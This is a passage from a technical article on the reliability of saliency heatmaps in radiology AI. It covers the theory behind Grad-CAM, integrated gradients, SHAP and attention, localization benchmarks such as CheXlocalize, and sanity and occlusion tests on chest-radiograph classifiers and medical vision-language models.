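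They also proved a theorem for a simpler network with random weights and half of the grid cut off. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value in the cut-off half is positive wherever the image isn't black. The theorem covers only untrained networks, so the experiment is better evidence about networks in use.

The same experiment shows a limit that also applies to averaging networks. Cutting off nine of the 14 rows of cells, or 64% of the grid, stopped only 24% of the image from affecting the output, because each cell draws on pixels well outside the square it covers. HiResCAM left 61% of the image blank, including large areas that did affect the output. The guarantee is therefore exact only for cells. The software colours the pixels beneath each cell as if the cell's evidence came from them, which is only roughly true.

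Whether Grad-CAM is exact for a commercial product depends on its last few layers, and the public descriptions of Lunit's heatmap don't cover them.

### Saliency methods that work on the input

**Integrated gradients.** The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel measures the effect of a tiny change, and it can be zero for a pixel that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises with its input from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although lowering the input to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Their method starts from a baseline image, typically all black, and moves in a straight line to the real image, collecting gradients on the way. For each pixel,

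attribution = (pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient for that pixel along the line.

In the example this is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to the score for the image minus the score for the baseline, a property called completeness.

The method measures a difference from the baseline, so it assumes that the baseline represents "nothing there". Black is a poor baseline for a chest radiograph because air appears dark, and a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. If a pixel is as black as the baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero, and the pixel gets no attribution however much it affects the score.

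Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify their method because they could think of no experimental test that separated a bad model from a bad explanation. One axiom requires that a pixel with no effect on the network's output get zero attribution. Another requires that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs get the same attributions. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path, theirs is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. This result is weaker than it may sound because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each such proof applies only to a class of methods and a path chosen in advance.

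Occlusion covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score drops, then repeats this across the image. Because it measures an actual effect on the output, it is the natural reference for faithfulness. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation averaged 0.254, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is low, though higher than the correlations for the three existing methods they tested.

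The result of occlusion depends on the size of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels a side before settling on 35 as a compromise. A blank square is also unlike anything in the training images, so the score may drop because the picture looks strange rather than because the patch hid something important. Occlusion can also miss evidence that is present in several places. In the hospital-recognition experiment of Zech and colleagues, most regions of the radiograph were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering any one of them would probably have changed little.

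LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into patches of similar pixels, blanks out random combinations of them, and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's score from the patches that remain. Each patch's weight in the formula determines its colour on the heatmap. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 random combinations for each explanation. The formula treats the patches' contributions as separate and adds them up. This assumption fails if the model relies on two signs appearing together, such as a visible lung edge and the absence of vessels beyond it. The heatmap can also change depending on how the software draws the patches.

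SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from economics for dividing a shared cost. It starts from a baseline, switches on the features of the real image one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the score. It then averages each feature's effect over every possible order. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so software has to approximate. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 random radiographs from other patients as the baseline and drew 100 samples for each explanation. The resulting map compares the patient with those 50 others, and a different 50 could give a different map. Some approximations also mix parts of two images into combinations that don't appear in any model's training data.

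Even when computed exactly, SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are 0 and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. The averaging rule behind SHAP gives each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have been switched from 0 to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Two heatmaps of the same AI finding can therefore differ without either containing an error.

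**Attention maps.** Transformers, the other main type of image model, divide the image into patches and repeatedly update each patch's description by mixing in descriptions of other patches. An attention map shows the mixing proportions, called attention, as colours. It measures how much information the model mixed in from each patch, not how much the patch changed the score. It is also only a reliable guide to location if each description still represents its original patch after many rounds of mixing. Qiu cites a study of medical vision-language models (models that take an image and text and answer in text) that compared attention with occlusion. The two were negatively correlated in six of its seven tests, so patches with more attention tended to matter less.

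Grad-CAM can also run on a transformer, but the score can't be split into an exact sum of contributions from each place in the image. The transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained divides a radiograph into 400 patches and computes the score from one extra vector that combines information from all of them, rather than from an average over the patches.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

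In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that people can't infer from a map's completeness how the score would change if part of the image were different, which is what they most want to infer. Completeness still makes a map look trustworthy, because the map accounts for every part of the score.

One pixel is enough to see why. Let the baseline brightness be 0 and the pixel's actual brightness 0.8. With a single pixel, completeness fixes the attribution as the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Consider these models:

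- Model A rises from 0 to 0.5 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.6, and stays flat after that.
- Model B stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.7, then climbs steeply and passes through 0.5 at 0.8.
- Model C starts at 0.5, falls to 0 by 0.7, and from there on is identical to B.

A and B both get an attribution of 0.5, but a small change to the pixel changes B's output a lot and A's not at all. B and C behave identically near the actual image, yet C gets an attribution of 0. The attribution depends on the model's behavior as far away as the baseline, while the user wants to know how the model behaves near this image.

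The general theorem has conditions on the method, the baseline and the models. The method must be complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each pixel, each pixel gets the attribution its own function would give it alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The set of models that could have produced the map must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with straight-line behaviour elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet.

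Under these conditions, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the image, some model in the set has both. Now suppose a user tries to decide from the attribution alone whether a pixel affects the score. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly answering yes and specificity the chance of correctly answering no, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

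Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1 (0.5 + 0.5), and no rule for reading the map is guaranteed to do better. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result from single pixels to groups of pixels, so it also applies when a user asks about a whole region.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a large set of models, and the methods might work better on the networks that training actually produces. It doesn't apply to linear models, because most methods are exactly right for them. The CAM identity therefore still holds, since the step from cells to class score in an averaging network is linear. The step from pixels to cells is not linear, and CAM offers no guarantee about it. Plain gradients are also exempt, and reliable, for small enough changes, but hiding a nodule is not a small change.

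Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether trained networks do better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images, of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects, and tried to use the attributions to predict how the output would respond to changes in single pixels. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, and so were plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. On data tables with a few columns, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The image result is discouraging, but it concerns single pixels, which rarely matter much in a photograph, while a radiologist wants to know about a shadow made up of thousands of them.

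*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, and suggests these as a way forward.

The more direct remedy is to change the image and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough repeated runs will answer the user's question with any desired reliability, provided there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change as the image changes. Their example is a watermark of ten pixels, much like the metal token in the hospital experiment. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Covering one suspicious shadow and comparing the scores takes only two runs, but the result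 applies only to that way of covering it.

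## Benchmarks of whether heatmaps mark the right place

The simplest test of a heatmap compares it with a radiologist's outline of the finding, without considering how the model works. Much of the evidence about heatmaps in radiology comes from such comparisons, and most of it is unfavourable. How unfavourable it is depends on the measure used, because a map can fail on one common measure and pass on the other.

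### Two ways to score a map

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A heatmap has no edge, so researchers first pick a threshold and keep only the part of the map above it. Suppose the lesion has an area of 1, and the remaining region has an area of 4 and covers the whole lesion. The shared area is 1 and the total area is 4, so the IoU is 0.25. In general, a region n times the size of the lesion has an IoU of at most 1/n.

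Coarse maps therefore have a low maximum score. One cell of the 10 by 10 grid described earlier covers about 12 square centimetres of a standard film, and a round nodule 2 cm across covers about 3. A map that highlighted only the correct cell would score about 0.26 for this nodule, and 0.06 for one 1 cm across.

The hit rate is the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map falls inside the radiologists' outline. It doesn't take area into account, so it penalises coarse maps less than area-based measures do. But it favours large findings, because the hottest point is more likely to fall inside a large outline.

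*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) includes two examples in which the measures give conflicting results. In one, a map for pleural effusion had an IoU of 0.078 with the reference, but counted as a hit because its hottest point was inside the reference. In the other, a radiologist's outline of an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the middle of the chest, with the heart and large vessels) had an IoU of 0.682, but counted as a miss because the representative point was outside the reference.

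*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts radiology reports, argues that IoU is "the wrong yardstick" for such maps, because a model can attend to the right region without its map tracing the lesion's edge. That seems fair for a radiologist checking a flagged finding, who can see the edge of a nodule and mainly needs to know whether the map points at it. But developers also have an interest in using this more lenient measure, and a map can point at the right place by chance.

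### CheXlocalize

Saporta and colleagues built the CheXlocalize benchmark, in which they named Lunit, Annalise and Qure.ai, and published the final version in 2022. They trained networks on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of more than 220,000 chest radiographs with image-level labels, and tested the networks' saliency maps on 668 separate radiographs from 500 patients.

The researchers used three network architectures (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4) and seven saliency methods. They ran Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on all three architectures, and occlusion, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation only on DenseNet-121. For each combination, they trained and pooled 30 networks.

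The test covered ten findings. It left out fractures, because the test images had fewer than ten examples, and pneumonia, because doctors don't diagnose it from the image alone. Two board-certified radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others drew a second set and marked the most representative point of each finding. The human benchmark is this second set's score against the reference, which shows how well radiologists agree with each other.

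Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination of heatmap method and network, but it was still clearly worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24.0% lower than theirs in the published version (26.6% in the preprint), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. Chapagai and colleagues later used a single DenseNet on findings from the same collection and got a hit rate of 0.575, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

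The gap was largest for lung lesions, the category that includes nodules. Grad-CAM was 76.2% worse than the radiologists on IoU and 65.9% worse on hit rate. The radiologists' hit rate was 0.850, so Grad-CAM's was about 0.29. This estimate is rough because the images contained few lesions. At that rate, a radiologist who accepted a nodule flag only when the heatmap's hottest point lay on the nodule would reject about seven in ten correct flags.

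Good classification did not guarantee good localization. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the networks had an AUROC of 0.969, among the highest of the ten. But the hottest point fell on a device in only about 36% of cases, compared with 93% for radiologists. This may be partly because a tube is thin, so the centre of a coarse heatmap cell can easily fall beside it.

Grad-CAM scored higher than the radiologists on IoU for two findings, atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). For consolidation, its score was 56.1% higher. I would give this result little weight, judging by the radiologists' own hit rate for consolidation.

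That rate was only 0.510, so about half the time the point that one group chose lay outside the other group's outline. Qiu also found that the benchmark outlines typically had 68% of the area of the reference outlines, so even a perfectly placed one would typically score no more than 0.68 for overlap. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places at once. The coarse grid probably explains much of this. Localization was better when the model's confidence was higher.

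### The best method depends on the finding

*MedicalPatchNet* repeats the hit-rate test on CheXlocalize with a different kind of network, which cuts the radiograph into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores. Its map therefore shows exactly what each square contributed. The table compares the hit rates of two versions of this map, one of them weighted by the model's confidence, with those of Grad-CAM on an ordinary network and of the radiologists in CheXlocalize.

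| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | Patch map, weighted | Patch map, unweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung opacity | 0.559 | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.395 |
| Atelectasis | 0.870 | 0.406 | 0.490 | 0.389 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.464 | 0.269 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.540 | 0.482 |
| Edema | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.601 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.957 | 0.392 | 0.419 | 0.320 |
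| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.281 | 0.564 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.718 | 0.308 | 0.466 | 0.372 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.498 | 0.794 |
| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.409 | 0.668 |

The weighted patch map is best for six findings, the unweighted one for three and Grad-CAM for edema, by a hair. The differences can be large. The unweighted map finds support devices far more often than the weighted one, but does much worse on cardiomegaly. A vendor that chose one method for its good average would therefore give radiologists a poor map for some findings. (The lung lesion and pneumothorax rows rest on few cases, and their confidence intervals are very wide.)

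Benchmarks may underrate heatmaps on cardiomegaly, because radiologists outline the whole heart, whereas saliency methods tend to highlight the edges that show its size. A hot spot just outside the outline can count as a miss even though it marks relevant evidence.

### Which cases count

Saporta and colleagues scored only true positives, cases where the finding was present and the model had detected it. This was reasonable because the benchmark radiologists knew which findings were present and only had to locate them, while the model had to detect them first. Counting the model's missed findings would have mixed detection errors with location errors. But a radiologist at work also receives wrong flags. In the odds formula from the first section, true positives give only the numerator, the share of right flags with plausible maps.

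Testing only the cases a model classified correctly can also make its heatmaps look more accurate than they are overall. *LENS* (2026) describes a mammography model trained on image-level labels. Its heatmaps had a hit rate of 86.5% on the 140 mammograms the model classified correctly and 36.5% on the 53 it got wrong. Radiologists had marked a lesion in all of these mammograms, so the 36.5% figure doesn't show what the maps look like on healthy breasts.

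*MedicalPatchNet* also reports IoU with the model's errors included, which reverses the ranking. On true positives alone, Grad-CAM++ scores 0.238, compared with 0.168 for the weighted patch map. With false positives and false negatives included, the patch map scores 0.069, compared with 0.054 for Grad-CAM++. The paper treats the second comparison as more relevant to clinical use.

The arithmetic makes that doubtful. The IoU is zero whenever the patient doesn't have the finding, because there is no reference region, and whenever the map leaves a finding unmarked. The combined score is therefore roughly the true-positive score multiplied by the share of cases that are true positives. Dividing the combined score by the true-positive score gives a share of about 41% for the patch map and 23% for Grad-CAM++. So the patch map seems to have scored higher overall because it marked fewer healthy images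 or missed fewer findings, even though its marks on real findings overlapped less with the reference regions. Neither score shows whether a map would have looked suspicious when the AI flagged a finding that wasn't there.

Pooling 30 networks also improved the maps in CheXlocalize. When Saporta and colleagues used the best single network instead, IoU fell for all ten findings and the hit rate fell for six. A product that runs one network may therefore do worse than the benchmark results.

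### Boxes of the same size in other places

The heart is near the middle of every frontal chest radiograph, so a large box in the middle will overlap an enlarged heart without any help from AI. Qiu measured how much of a localization score comes from this kind of regularity, using 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn on 880 NIH images. The test works like this:

1. Cut the map at half its range and draw a box around the largest connected region that remains.
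2. Count a success if this box and the radiologist's box have an IoU of at least 0.1.
3. Place boxes of the same size elsewhere: one shifted, one at random and one at the centre of the image. For each finding, use whichever of the three does best as the control.
4. Count the finding as a win for the map only if it beats the control by a statistically significant margin in each of three training runs.

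With a DenseNet-121, CAM succeeded in 48% of cases, averaged over eight findings, and its control, a box placed without regard to the location the map highlights, succeeded in 37%. Grad-CAM succeeded in 53% and its control in 36%. Each control therefore reached more than two thirds of the success rate of the method it was compared with.

The control for CAM succeeded every time for cardiomegaly. CAM boxes are large at this threshold, and an enlarged heart is also large and always lies in about the same place. A high score for cardiomegaly is therefore not evidence that the map located anything. Qiu left out cardiomegaly and compared the other seven findings.

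Standard maps beat the control on only two to four of those seven findings, depending on the network, the method and the overlap measure. CAM on the DenseNet did not beat it on nodules or pneumonia. These counts are a minimum, because Qiu picked the strongest control after seeing the results, which made it hard to beat. Each finding also had only 79 to 180 boxes, so a small real advantage could go undetected.

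For nodules, Grad-CAM's maps carried some information about location but were of little use. A related measure is the share of the map's box that lies inside the radiologist's box. Grad-CAM reached the required 10% for only about 13% of nodules. Its result differed from the control's in seven to ten cases per training run, and in all of them Grad-CAM succeeded and the control failed.

If nobody could beat the control, losing to it would show only that the task is hard, so Qiu gave the CheXlocalize radiologists the same test, scoring one group's outlines against the other's. The radiologists beat the control on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that a fixed box did not already solve, depending on which group served as the reference and how the outlines were converted to boxes. Qiu used only findings that both groups had marked, which made the task easier for the radiologists. Standard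 maps beat the control on two or three findings in the same collection. On the measure that uses only the map's box as the denominator, Grad-CAM averaged 0.598, slightly below its control's 0.606.

Qiu also built a map that uses no disease labels. It compares each patch of a radiograph with the same patch in 1,000 other radiographs and highlights whatever is unusual. The map is the same whether the question is about a nodule or an effusion, yet it succeeded in 50% of cases, about as often as CAM. A map can therefore get a decent localization score without containing any information about the classifier.

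*MedicalPatchNet* makes the same point with a thought experiment in which every radiograph with a fracture carries the letter R, every other one carries the letter L, and a network uses only the letters. A saliency method that correctly highlighted the letters would never mark a fracture, so it would score lower on the benchmark than a method that highlighted bones at random and sometimes marked one.

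### How thresholds and box rules move the score

Researchers choose the threshold for cutting the map, and the choice can matter more than the saliency method. These are Qiu's results for CAM, counted over all 984 boxes:

| Cut, as a share of the map's range | Typical box area, relative to the radiologist's | IoU of at least 0.1 | IoU of at least 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 5.9 times | 53% | 14% |
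| 0.70 | 2.1 times | 59% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 times | 59% | 6% |

The usual cut of 0.50 gives the worst result in the third column and the best in the fourth. Smaller boxes are closer to the right size but do worse in the fourth column. This is probably because the few findings a map can match closely are big ones, such as enlarged hearts, which a smaller box no longer covers. Even at the best cut, CAM reaches an IoU of 0.5 in only one case out of seven.

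The rule for drawing the box matters most for maps with several separate hot spots. Researchers can draw it around the largest region, the region with the hottest point, or everything above the cut. The success rates of CAM and Grad-CAM changed by about two percentage points or less between these rules. Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies the CAM map by the map of unusual patches. It succeeded in 64% of cases with the first rule, 42% with the second and 44% with the third, so it scored higher than both CAM and Grad-CAM under the first rule but lower than both under the other two. Qiu also designed PACE using the same boxes that were used to score it, because the NIH collection has no separate set for tuning. On CheXlocalize, with the same settings and counting an IoU of at least 0.1 as a success, PACE scored higher than Grad-CAM but lower than CAM.

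Two published localization scores can be compared only if the papers used the same threshold and box rule, and Qiu found that papers rarely state these choices.

Some developers avoid thresholds by asking clinicians to grade the maps by eye. The 95% match in *PulmoX-Net* came from this kind of grading. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts rated 54.3% of 116 attention maps on chest radiographs as acceptable, or 62% if partial overlap counts. They judged that 26.7% missed the disease entirely, mostly because the colour was on hardware such as pacemaker leads. Grading by eye is a weak test because the grader sees the colour before deciding where the finding is.

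### Mammograms, CT and MRI

On mammograms, how well a heatmap marks the right place again depends on the type of finding. *Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning* (2025) describes a map built from a network's predictions on small windows of the image. Its hit rate was 77% for suspicious calcifications (bright specks of calcium), 52% for masses and 27% for asymmetries. It hit none of the 24 cases of architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of shape.

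These figures use a detection threshold of 25%. At 50%, the rates drop to 57% for calcifications, 27% for masses and 4% for asymmetries. The paper gives an overall hit rate of 64% at the 25% threshold, but averaging its rows weighted by the number of cases gives an overall rate of 50%.

*LENS* reported higher hit rates in the same order, with 87.5% for calcifications, 73.8% for masses and 42.9% for 14 architectural distortions. A distortion often has no bright centre for a map to highlight. Radiologists also find distortions hard to see, so the maps do worst where radiologists would most welcome help. The overall hit rate was 73.1%, but the IoU was 0.245, about what the oversized region in the first example would score.

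Head CT gives one of the better results. Rafati, Hoseyni and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification*, tested nine variants of CAM at three layers of a network that detects bleeding in the brain. The best combination reached an IoU of about 0.40 against hand-drawn outlines. Fresh blood is bright on CT, which may make it easier to locate than a faint shadow on a chest film. Rafati and colleagues also report a "loose hit rate", which counts any overlap between the map and the bleed, so a map that coloured the whole head would score 100%.

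*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with nearly all the others. Grad-CAM reached a mean IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 on 912 CT images. A coarse map can overlap that well only if the tumours are large compared with the map's cells, or if the network's grid is unusually fine. The result may be right for those images, but it is a poor guide to how well Grad-CAM locates small nodules on chest radiographs.

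For brain tumours on MRI, *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.157 for Grad-CAM and 0.259 for Grad-CAM++. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold for each image that best matched the reference outline, which a product in use would not have.

Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, tested six networks that classify brain tumours and compared their maps with expert outlines on 165 images. The best hit rate was 25.5%, and no IoU reached 0.08. The scoring method almost guaranteed the low IoUs. Asare kept the hottest 20% of each map, while the average tumour covered 1.6% of the image, so a region that contained the whole tumour would score about 1.6 ÷ 20 = 0.08. The best maps scored 0.076, so in most cases the hottest 20% must have contained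 nearly the whole tumour, although the single hottest point was usually outside it. Other maps were bad even allowing for this. With DINOv2-L, Grad-CAM put only half as much of its colour on the tumour as an evenly coloured image would have.

### Who is to blame for a misplaced map

When a heatmap marks the wrong place, the model may have used the wrong evidence, or the saliency method may have inaccurately shown what the model used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that their benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, but two MRI experiments help somewhat in doing so.

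*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) uses tasks in which the right place is known in advance, such as predicting the volume of one brain structure from a scan. Grad-CAM on the last layer had a true positive rate of 0.84 for the volume of the caudate nucleus but zero for the brightness of the putamen, a neighbouring structure. Applying Grad-CAM to earlier layers, which have finer grids, did not fix the problem. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image, scored at least 0.99 on both tasks. Because SmoothGrad found the right structures, the network was evidently using them, and the error was in Grad-CAM's heatmaps.

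Asare's data support this. On three of the transformers, Grad-CAM placed 33% to 42% of its colour in the outer tenth of the image, which is mostly empty background. Removing the background lowered these networks' accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, while removing the brain and leaving the background lowered it almost to chance. The networks were relying on the brain, so a radiologist who rejected their answers because of the colour at the border would have rejected mostly correct ones.

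## Tests of whether a heatmap reflects the model

A heatmap can highlight the right anatomy and still carry no information about the model. Qiu's map of unusual patches, made without using the classifier, matched radiologists' boxes about as often as CAM did. Standard saliency methods do use the model, but the image can dominate the result. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns zero to black pixels, so the outlines of bright structures such as the ribs and heart can appear even if the gradients are random.

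Researchers test whether a heatmap reflects the model by scrambling the model's weights to see whether the heatmap changes, retraining the model to see whether it produces the same heatmap, and hiding part of the image to see whether the model's output changes.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without any model or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. For a stricter test, they replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each step. By the last step none of the learned weights remain, so a map that depends on them should look different from the original.

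Randomising a network's weights layer by layer, starting from the top, changed the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, gave the same map however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its map of one photograph still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the correlation between the signed values of the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A reader who saw only the size of the values, and not their sign, would have missed the change.

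In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the random labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than guessing on new ones. They give the example of CT scans. If someone assigned diagnoses to the scans at random and the explanation stayed the same, it could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis. The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed again, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

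Grad-CAM's passing result depends somewhat on how one measures change. Adebayo and colleagues also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps of photographs stayed about as close to the original maps as guided backpropagation's did. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which probably keeps the SSIM high even when the hot spot moves.

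### Four criteria on chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, brought the scrambling test to radiology and added three others. They trained networks on 10,675 radiographs labelled for pneumothorax and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia, and tested eight saliency methods on these criteria:

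- Utility: the map's strongest pixels lie inside the region that radiologists marked.
- Sensitivity to weights: the map changes when the weights are random.
- Repeatability: a second network of the same design, trained separately, gives a similar map.
- Reproducibility: a network of a different design gives a similar map.

The utility test also included the average of all the regions that radiologists had marked in the training and validation images, a picture that is the same for every patient and involves no model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this picture scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. The only method to beat it was XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but colours whole regions instead of single pixels. XRAI scored 0.224 and 0.519, and networks trained on marked locations scored 0.404 and 0.596.

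The table gives the results for pneumothorax first and pneumonia second. "Repeats" means that the maps from two separately trained networks of the same design have an SSIM above 0.5.

| Method | Beats the average picture | Changes with random weights | Repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes |
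| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes |
| Integrated gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, smoothed integrated gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no |

XRAI located findings best, but it failed the scrambling test on both collections because its maps barely changed when the model's trained weights were replaced with random ones. A hospital that chose its saliency method by localization alone would have picked XRAI despite this failure. XRAI's regions probably follow boundaries in the image, which don't depend on the weights. Its maps still reflected the model to some extent, since they located findings better with trained weights than with random ones.

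Guided backpropagation passed the test used by Arun and colleagues but failed in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, possibly because of the threshold for passing. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its maps from before and after scrambling the network's weights were less similar than the trained network's maps of two different radiographs. Chest radiographs resemble each other, so their maps may too, which would make the threshold easier to meet.

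In the repeatability tests, SmoothGrad did worst, with an SSIM of 0.176 between two networks trained for pneumothorax, while two trained detectors reached 0.976. That comparison overstates the detectors' repeatability, because a pneumothorax usually fills a small part of the film and two nearly blank outlines are bound to look alike. Low repeatability doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, because two networks can reach the same accuracy from different evidence, and then faithful maps should differ. It is still a practical problem for a radiologist, since after a software update the highlighted area on the same film could move even if the score stayed the same.

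### Whether the scrambling test is sound

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's result depends on the images used. If every image shows one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. A method that described each network correctly would then produce two similar maps and fail the test.

The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compared a network trained to name the digit with one trained to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test, so the paper concludes that such tests give no reason to prefer one to the other.

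Given this objection, failing the test is weaker evidence against a heatmap, particularly on chest radiographs, which nearly all share one layout. Passing still doesn't show that a heatmap is accurate, because the map can change with the weights and still give a wrong picture of what the network relies on. Grad-CAM passes the scrambling test, but in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues it highlighted an animal in rows of pixels that could not affect the output.

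The Grad-CAM maps of Chapagai and colleagues also passed. When they gave the final layer random weights, the average rank correlation between old and new maps was 0.030 for their convolutional network and −0.125 for their transformer. The convolutional network's maps were almost certain to pass, because each map is the sum of the channels multiplied by the final layer's weights, so random weights produce a different map. The transformer result is more informative because no such formula applies to its maps.

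### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion tests the map against the model's behaviour. Hiding a patch that the map marks as important should change the output. The reverse procedure starts with most of the image hidden and restores the parts that the map ranks highest. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how much of a model's confidence such partial images kept, using brain MRI and chest radiographs. Random masks sometimes did better than established saliency methods.

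Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran the most direct test of this kind on medical vision-language models in *Attention Without Grounding*. They tested Google's open medical model MedGemma, both in its base version and after further training on part or all of its layers. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, which is built for chest radiographs, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about findings.

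The occlusion test took these steps:

1. Divide the radiograph into a grid of 16 by 16 patches (8 by 8 for Qwen3-VL).
2. Cover each patch in turn with grey and record how far the model's preference for its original answer falls.
3. Rank the patches by this effect and by the attention that the model gave them, and correlate the two rankings.

A faithful attention map would give a clearly positive correlation. The table shows what they found on PadChest, a Spanish collection with radiologists' boxes.

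| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion effect | Share of attention inside the box | Share of occlusion effect inside the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| MedGemma, some layers retrained | −0.050 | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

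The negative correlations are statistically reliable but small, so attention is nearly useless for finding the patches that matter, and looking where the heatmap shows low attention would not work well either. On a second collection, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, between 0.053 and 0.061, but attention was no more useful there.

The last two columns show that MedGemma's answers depended on the radiologists' box more than its attention suggested. A radiologist who dismissed an answer because the colour lay elsewhere would have been misled by the map, since the model was using the right region to some extent.

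LLaVA-RAD's attention correlates positively with the effect of hiding each patch, but this is no evidence that either is related to the disease, because the model hardly uses the image. It gave the same answer without the radiograph 99.1% of the time, so hiding a patch changes almost nothing. A rank correlation ignores the size of the changes, so it can be positive even when all 256 are tiny.

Integrated gradients and two attention-based methods also correlated negatively with occlusion for every version of MedGemma, and two other saliency methods had correlations close to zero.

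### How well the ordinary classifiers did

Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared maps with radiologists' outlines on 643 cases from CheXlocalize. No method for a vision-language model put more than 22% of its colour inside the outline. On PadChest, base MedGemma's attention covered the radiologists' boxes slightly less than it covered shifted or random boxes.

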